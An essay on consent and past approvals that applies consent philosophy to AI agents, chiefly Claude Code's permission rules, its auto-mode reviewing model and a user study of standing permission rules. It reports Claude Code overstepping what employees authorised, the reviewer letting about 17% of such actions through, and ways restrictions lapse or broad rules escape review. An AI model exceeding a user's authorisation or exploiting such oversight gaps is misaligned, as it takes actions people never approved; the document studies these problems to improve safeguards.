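Suppose Rosa tells the assistant to stop paying Barlow because a delivery was short, but the assistant has a note showing that the short delivery came from another firm. The assistant should stop the payments, show her the note, and resume only if she changes her mind.

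It makes sense to treat a mistaken yes differently from a mistaken no because nobody may spend Rosa's money without her permission. Ignoring a mistaken yes leaves that protection in place, but she would lose it if the assistant could ignore her no whenever it judged that she had her facts wrong.

This is a problem for the version of the evidence reading that the price rise showed works best, which concerns Rosa's informed willingness. If Rosa were informed, she would agree to pay Barlow, so an assistant that followed her informed willingness would pay against her explicit instruction because of a delivery note she has never seen. The evidence reading therefore needs a separate rule that a present refusal stands until the person who made it withdraws it. Better information can then stop the assistant from relying on a past approval, but it can't justify overriding a refusal.

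### Approvals on good evenings

In the last of the harder versions of the case, Rosa approved invoices only on evenings after good sales, and the twelfth invoice is due after a bad week. Suppose the assistant considers two possibilities equally likely: Rosa approves 98% of such invoices regardless of sales, or her mood affects her and she approves 98% after good sales but only 40% after bad ones.

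| What the assistant has on record | Chance that Rosa is steady | Chance that she approves after a bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 69% |
| Eleven approvals after good sales | 50% | 69% |
| The same eleven, and one approval after a bad week | 71% | 81% |
| The same eleven, and one refusal after a bad week | 3% | 42% |

The eleven approvals don't show how settled her wishes are, because she would have given them either way. A single approval after a bad week raises the estimate just above the 80% needed when an unwanted payment is five times as bad as asking her. An assistant that wants to know how settled her wishes are should therefore bring her some invoices on bad evenings, even though she is more likely to refuse them.

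If her mood does affect her, it is also unclear which answer represents what she wants. The evidence reading concerns her willingness now, during a bad week, but the payment will still matter when her mood has changed. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) calls this problem vacillation. Following whatever the person thinks at the moment of acting may mean ignoring a decision she made when she was calmer, better informed or more sober. Chwang cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's proposal that the decision she made most voluntarily should count, with earlier decisions perhaps taking precedence in a tie.

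Chwang doubts that this always works. He imagines a creature that is muddled for nearly all its life and likes wearing its red hat. During five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. It is far from clear that this order should govern the rest of its life. Rosa's moods are even harder to rank. She may be relaxed and clear-headed after good sales, or so pleased that she barely looks at the bill, and a bad week may leave her gloomy or, for once, attentive to what things cost.

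Psychologists often call states such as fear, anger and excitement "hot" and calm states "cold". People in one state can misjudge how they will feel in the other. Sun thinks we tend to underestimate the importance of pain, fear and anxiety while we are calm, and that we usually don't feel them fully until the time to act approaches. Experience should reduce such errors. Rosa has been through plenty of bad weeks and probably has some idea of how they affect her, but someone about to make a first jump from a canyon edge has little experience to judge by.

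On the grant reading, her good mood matters much less. Each of the eleven approvals permitted one payment, and cheerfulness does not normally invalidate consent. Sun lists conditions that do, such as a threat at gunpoint or severe intoxication, and quotes Hurd's stricter view that any emotional disturbance makes consent suspect. Taken literally, Hurd's view would cast doubt on many ordinary decisions at work. But Sun is concerned with acts that are seriously wrong without consent, and accepts much looser standards for minor ones, such as brushing past a stranger on a crowded bus.

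Sun also points out that people need to know more before making a decision they can't reverse, as when a shopper checks a sweater more carefully because the shop doesn't accept returns. A passing mood also seems to matter more when a decision can't be reversed. If Rosa says on a good evening that the assistant needn't keep asking about Barlow's bills, the permission can stand because she can withdraw it the next morning. But if she is about to commit the shop to five years of minimum orders in the same mood, the assistant would do well to suggest that she sleep on it.

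An assistant might also deliberately ask Rosa on good evenings, having learned that she says yes more often then. This isn't lying, so Bromwich and Millum's account of deception doesn't show that her approvals are invalid. Chwang holds that consent is invalid if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties, as brainwashing does, but he leaves open exactly which causes count. A good mood doesn't stop Rosa from reading a bill and thinking about it, so her approvals probably still permit the payments, though she could reasonably object to an assistant managing her this way. The approvals are even weaker evidence, however, because the assistant asked when it expected her to say yes.

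### Refusals in distress

A mood can also affect someone's decision to withdraw permission. PRESENT DISSENT, Dougherty's rule that a present refusal defeats earlier consent, applies only to a "well-formed" refusal. In one of his borderline cases, the Sirens' song has driven Odysseus insane, and his sailors may ignore his orders to untie him. In another, a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, then finds the pain and fear unbearable and asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may carry on, because the patient's state of mind makes the refusal ill-formed.

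The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder version of the Odysseus story. The song of his "Subtle Sirens" changes what listeners prefer without driving them mad, so Odysseus calmly and rationally decides to spend his life listening to it instead of going home to his wife and son. He had foreseen this and asked his sailors to keep him tied to the mast. Dougherty thinks they must now release him, because holding a rational man against his present will amounts to kidnapping. When he put the case to the audience at a philosophy conference, they voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep him bound. An informal vote proves little about who is right, but this one led Dougherty to leave open what exactly counts as a well-formed refusal.

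Sun disagrees with him about the surgery. She thinks the surgeon violates the patient by continuing, even if the patient agreed beforehand and will be glad afterwards. She supports this with the case of a person who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too frightened to go through with it. A partner who ignores her commits rape, and his act seems worse the more frightened she is. If distress made a refusal count for less, his act should seem less bad as her fear increased.

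Sun also says that Dougherty regards pain and fear as an "alien cause" that undermines the patient's ability to withdraw, which is not quite Dougherty's position. Dougherty uses the phrase for the Subtle Sirens' song, a case where he thinks the refusal should prevail. In his view, being too disturbed to decide disqualifies the surgical patient, whatever caused the disturbance.

Sun's view that withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it has the same result, since a refusal counts even from someone too terrified to give valid consent. This view assumes that mistakenly holding back is safer than mistakenly going ahead. The surgery is an awkward case for it, because a surgeon who stops halfway may leave the patient worse off than before. Sun accepts that overriding a refusal can be right overall, for instance to prevent a suicide. She and Dougherty could therefore agree that a surgeon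 should finish if stopping would be fatal, but disagree about whether the patient has been wronged.

Holding back can also do damage in the shop. Suppose that after a terrible week Rosa says, "Stop paying everyone." She is angry but sane, so on Dougherty's rule her refusal counts and the assistant must stop. On the evidence reading, her refusal shows what she wants now but may be poor evidence of what she will want on Monday. The assistant can respect both points by holding the payments and asking again once she has calmed down. It should also tell her immediately if a bill can't wait, because she may not have thought about it.

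### Instructions against a later self

Rosa might anticipate this and tell the assistant on a calm day in January, "If I panic after a bad week and tell you to stop paying suppliers, ignore me." If she later panics and tells it to stop, should the assistant follow the January instruction or the new one?

The problem is much graver when a person signs an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia, and later, when she has it, wants to be treated. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Two common reasons for respecting people's choices give the directive different weight. One is that people usually know what is good for them. On that basis, the directive is weak evidence of what is good for the patient now, since she signed it before she knew what living with dementia would be like. The other is that people are entitled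 to shape their lives by their own values, even unwisely. That gives the directive a stronger claim, because she signed it when she could still reason about those values.

The two reasons resemble the two readings of an approval history. Under the first, a past choice is information that can go out of date, while under the second it is an exercise of authority that can remain in force after the person changes their mind.

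Sun thinks it would be wrong to deny the patient treatment. Her argument from bodily integrity applies even to people who can no longer make autonomous choices, and she uses it to explain why young children should have some say over how others touch them. Chwang similarly doubts the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's suggestion that earlier consent can rule out later refusals if the person explicitly says so when consenting. That would seem to permit killing a mildly senile person who once asked to die in that condition but now wants to live.

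A person can change their mind while thinking clearly. Sun borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a fortune and to become more conservative with age. He signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may feel committed to two different people. Nothing is wrong with the older man's reasoning, so his request is harder to dismiss as a passing state than Rosa's outburst after a bad week.

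Neither the dementia case nor Sun's argument about bodies shows that Rosa cannot bind herself over money. But Dougherty's rule covers property, and under it her January instruction would not override a well-formed refusal in October. The assistant could still use the instruction to interpret what she says, as a sign that "stop paying everyone" may be an outburst. She could also give it a more modest instruction, such as to pay nothing for two days after any order to stop, and to treat the order as final only if she then repeats it. That would protect her from her own panic without taking away her power to refuse.

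### Approval after the fact

Once Rosa learns that she has been paying Barlow for a year, she may say it doesn't matter. Chwang argues that such later endorsement can be a kind of consent and make an earlier act permissible.

Chwang identifies the attitude behind consent as not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to demand compensation. Gratitude is different, because if a prankster threw Chwang's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion had crawled into it, Chwang could be glad and still demand payment for his ruined belongings. Wanting is different too, because people can consent to things they don't want, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant instead of his own. A person can have this attitude before or after an act, and Chwang sees no reason why it should count only beforehand.

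One objection to relying on later consent is that lightning might strike the person before she can give it, so whether the act was permissible would depend on luck. Chwang answers that earlier consent has the same weakness. A surgeon may have excellent evidence that a patient agreed yesterday when someone forged the form. Luck matters for both kinds of consent if we judge people by the facts, but not if we judge them by what they could reasonably believe.

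Sun's reply, a variation on her case of the unwanted cosmetic surgery, is more damaging. In this version, the patient is upset about the result for years, though not enough to press charges, and eventually stops minding. Sun argues that on Chwang's view the surgeon turns out to have done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. Bromwich and Millum add that if someone controlled a decision by deceit, the victim's later change in attitude does not make the decision any less controlled when it was made.

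It is more plausible that Rosa's shrug forgives the earlier payments than that it makes them permitted all along. If the assistant had disguised the name, she could forgive it and still think it had wronged her. On either reading, her response is better evidence about later payments than all eleven approvals, because it is the first time she has shown her attitude to Barlow while knowing who Barlow is. If she adds, "Just carry on paying them," she also gives permission that the misread approvals may never have given.

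The assistant should not pay an invoice and count on Rosa not minding afterward. Chwang's best example, taken from John Stuart Mill, is an officer who seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. Invoices are rarely that urgent, so the assistant can usually ask Rosa first.

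## How AI agents store and reuse earlier approvals

An AI agent that records its user's approvals needs a rule for using them, and its designers have to write that rule without knowing who the user will be. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its permission system in detail. The agent edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks before most of these actions.

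### Stored rules as standing grants

When Claude Code asks to run a command, the programmer can usually answer "Yes", "No" or "Yes, and don't ask again". A plain yes covers one action. "Don't ask again" saves an "allow" rule, and Claude Code then runs matching commands without asking. That rule is a standing grant, as Rosa's click on "always allow" would be.

How long an approval lasts depends on the type of action. In an older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation, "don't ask again" is permanent for a shell command within a project folder, but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. In the current version, Anthropic keeps both time limits but applies a saved command rule throughout the project's repository. Programmers can list and delete their saved rules, but they have to remember to check them.

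These rules closely match the grant reading. They do not weaken over time or when the programmer shows signs of having changed their mind. Their scope is also clearer than in Rosa's case, because Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when it can show the user everything the answer would allow. If the agent wants to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the option names `npm test *`, where the star stands for any further text, so the programmer can see that the rule covers more than that one command.

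But the rule matches the text of a command rather than its effect. If a colleague rewrites the tests, the old rule still lets the new ones run. The same problem arose when the supplier doubled its prices but stayed under Rosa's 400-pound limit.

Users can also save "deny" rules, which block matching actions, and "ask" rules, which make Claude Code ask the user every time. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of which is newest. This goes further than Dougherty's PRESENT DISSENT, because even an old refusal overrides a new approval until the user removes the deny rule.

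Allow rules are normally permanent, but Anthropic says that switching Claude Code to auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that permits every shell command, until the user leaves that mode. Narrow rules stay in force. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users created the broad rules for convenience while approving actions manually, and that these rules would exempt the most dangerous commands from the second model's review.

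If a past approval is strictly a standing grant, the suspension is hard to justify, because no user revoked anything. The suspension is closer to the rule in section 3.09 of the Restatement, under which changed circumstances can end an agent's authority. A programmer who allowed every command while watching the screen may have counted on being able to step in. But Anthropic applies the suspension to everyone, without estimating what any particular user would want.

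### What a single yes covers

Besides the stored rules, Anthropic gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes these prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026), so the wording comes from copies that other people have posted. One of them, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, states that a user approving an action once "does NOT mean that they approve it in all contexts". It tells the model to confirm first unless the user has authorised such actions in advance in lasting written instructions, and adds that authorisation "stands for the scope specified, not beyond".

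This passage treats an approval as a grant with a narrow default scope. One yes permits one act, and the user must create any standing permission in writing. The passage contains no suggestion that the model should estimate from past approvals whether the user would agree again.

Another instruction is to finish agreed tasks without unnecessary re-confirmation. It appears in Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection extracted from the released software in June. The two instructions are compatible if approving a task also approves its ordinary steps, much as someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol. It is hard to tell an ordinary step from a new act that needs its own permission.

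The wording may differ between models. Piebald lists a long and a brief form of the guidance on acting with care, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* describes how Anthropic drastically shortened the prompt for the newer Fable 5 models. Sessions with those models may not include the sentence about contexts.

However, the principle still appears in the current documentation for auto mode. If a user says in conversation that a blocked action is allowed, Anthropic treats this as approval of one action unless the user made it a standing approval. The user also has to name what makes the action risky. For example, "You can force-push" is too general because force-pushing overwrites the shared history of a branch, and the user has not said which branch.

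Claude Code separates the decision about the current request from the decision about later ones most clearly when the agent first tries to read a file outside its working folders in auto mode. The user can allow or refuse the read, and can either apply that answer to all such reads from then on or have Claude Code ask again next time.

| What the user does in Claude Code | What it covers | What ends it |
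|---|---|---|
| Answers "Yes" to a prompt | One action | Carrying out the action |
| Chooses "don't ask again" for a command | Matching commands in the repository | Deleting the rule |
| Approves file edits for the session | Later file edits | The end of the session |
| Approves a named action in conversation in auto mode | One action, unless the user makes the approval standing | Carrying out the action |
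| Says "don't push" in auto mode | Matching actions | A later message that lifts the restriction |

### Restrictions and later instructions

A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. If the user says, "Wait until I review this," the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened. A refusal exercises the user's power to withhold permission, so even a confident prediction that the user would now agree does not cancel it.

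Claude Code does not save restrictions stated in conversation as rules. The reviewing model finds them by rereading the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the software condenses it, and the message containing the restriction may disappear. The same fault occurs in the event calculus when a withdrawal is not logged. An unwanted act can then go ahead, whereas the user only has to answer one more question if an approval is lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

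When the user lifts a restriction, the later instruction replaces the earlier one on both readings. On the evidence reading, the newer instruction is better evidence of what the user wants now, and on the grant reading, it revokes or changes what came before.

Games are an exception, because an earlier instruction can determine how the assistant should treat a later one. Suppose Rosa tells the assistant, "For the next ten minutes I'll play a panicking shop owner. Whatever I order, don't do it, just tell me how you'd reply." She then shouts, "Pay everyone at once!" The assistant should still follow her first instruction and only say how it would reply. This fits the grant reading better, because the first instruction governs later ones and does not lose weight when new ones arrive. The evidence reading can also explain the case if the set-up counts as evidence of what her later words mean.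 On either reading, she can end the game by making clear that she is serious.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, calls for more caution about instructions that unlock behaviour than about those that ask for restraint. If a message of doubtful origin asks Claude to be more careful, Claude can comply because it would do so whoever sent the request. Sun likewise sets a higher standard for giving consent than for withdrawing it.

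The constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) generally favors good judgment over strict rules, except where mistakes would be severe or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Both conditions can apply to old approvals, because someone who wants a harmful act done has a reason to present a harmless approval as if it covered that act.

### When a model misreads consent

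A model that treats approvals as grants still has to work out what they cover, and Anthropic has measured how often its reviewing model gets this wrong. It tested the model on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. Either the employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewing model let 17% through, about nine of the 52.

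In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a real sign of consent as covering it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), but this request did not authorise overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern".

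That remark leaves open whether a pattern of approvals would have been enough. If the approvals were evidence, a longer run would make another approval more likely. But single approvals do not add up to a standing grant, as in the case of Rosa's eleven invoices, so a model that waited for a pattern could make the same mistake later and with more confidence. Approvals are also common whatever the user's attitude. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of manual permission requests.

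The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on only about nine misses, and the 52 actions came from a single company's staff. The kind of mistake is more informative than the rate. The model had already detected the danger, so better detection of dangerous actions would not fix the problem. Anthropic says its attempts to fix it by rewording the model's instructions did more harm than good.

### Offering people a standing rule

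If agents can't reliably infer a standing grant, people could instead make one explicitly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people use that option. The 113 participants, all people in the United States who did not work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 overstepped, for example by adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

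Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven oversteps. In the third, participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

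| | Approving every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Oversteps approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions, in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overstepping than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with a reviewing model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all required actions in every design. Standing rules reduced the number of questions but took time to set up, so the study did not show a reliable overall time saving.

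Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 oversteps that ran, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. If they had approved oversteps at the same 40.3% rate as people who reviewed every action, they would have approved about 80. The design would then have blocked about 61% of oversteps, roughly the same as individual approval.

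It is unclear why they said yes more often. The assistant asked them only about categories they had set to "ask", so people inclined to refuse may have dropped out of the count by choosing "never". This cannot fully explain the difference, because even if participants had refused all 46 oversteps they were never asked about, they would have approved 54% of the total, still well above 40.3%. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

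Participants may also have wanted some of the acts that this study counts as oversteps. All 31 people whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed, and many travellers would be glad of the call. On the grant reading, their yes gave permission, so the assistant wronged nobody. Other approvals are more troubling because they conflict with what participants had said before the simulated day, when they were asked how the assistant should handle certain actions. In 56 cases, the assistant asked them to approve an overstep for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of these.

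The study has some weaknesses. It took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment. The original sample gave a similar result, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points less overstepping than individual approval, but it had only 16 people in the standing-rules group.

### Why people rarely make standing grants

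Participants gave a standing yes for only 7% of the rules, perhaps partly because the categories were too broad. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride that participants had asked for and a lounge pass they had not, so "allow" risked too much and "never" could block something useful. The "never" rules stopped 31 oversteps but also 11 required actions.

Breadth is only part of the explanation. Both actions involving private information were oversteps, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, oversteps that ran would have fallen from 148 to 112. Participants could not have known this when they set their rules, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

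Participants also hesitated to set standing rules when their preferences seemed settled. Yan had shown each participant two examples from every category before they set the rules. In 22 cases, a participant answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the matching standing rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in another 10. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

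These participants approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about but seldom gave up the right to be asked. An agent that treated their approvals as a standing grant would be assuming a permission that most of them had declined to give. Wu and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they tried to predict permissions from history.

Rosa might be more willing, however, because she has seen eleven invoices from one supplier, whereas Yan's participants set broad rules before they had seen the assistant do anything. Yan suggests that software could look for such repetition and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Someone who repeatedly approves messages to one colleague could permit those while the agent continues to ask about new recipients. The software would use past approvals to choose which rule to propose, and the user would grant standing permission by confirming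 it.

Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This saves effort but treats silence as permission. If Rosa is serving a customer when the countdown starts, her silence doesn't show that she agrees, so the design depends heavily on whether she can really undo the payment.

### Approvals tied to one effect in one state

A stricter design makes each approval valid for a single effect while certain facts remain the same. For Rosa's twelfth invoice, it would work as follows:

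1. The assistant works out exactly what the payment would do, such as sending 380 pounds to a particular bank account to settle invoice 12.
2. It shows Rosa this effect and stores her approval together with the facts it depends on, including the account details and the invoice's unpaid status.
3. Immediately before paying, it looks up those facts again and recalculates the effect.
4. If everything matches, it pays and marks the approval as used. If anything differs, it shows her the change and asks again.

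The assistant may act only if the effect is the one she approved, the listed facts are the same as when she approved it, and the assistant has not already used the approval. The check and the payment should happen as a single step where possible, because the account details could change between them.

This is the grant reading with the narrowest practical scope. It handles changes in the facts well, since a higher price or a new bank account cancels the approval without any estimate of what Rosa would think. It does not detect a change of mind, because her wishes are not on the list. It also does not help if she misreads "Barlow" as "Marlow", because the name will be the same at both checks. It treats a cheerful approval the same as a considered one. If nothing on the list changes, a seven-month-old approval of an unpaid invoice is still valid unless the designer adds a time limit.

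The designer also has to choose the facts carefully. If the list includes Rosa's exact bank balance, almost every approval will lapse before the assistant can use it. If it omits who owns the supplier, the assistant may pay a business she has never heard of. Even with a good list, Rosa has to approve every invoice.

Other designs allow limited reuse. Conleash, which Yan describes, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and the details of the request. For Rosa, the limits might be this supplier, this bank account and no more than 400 pounds. If she had agreed to those limits, the assistant could pay the twelfth invoice without asking. Choosing the limits from a single decision is risky. Yan also describes Janus, which includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.
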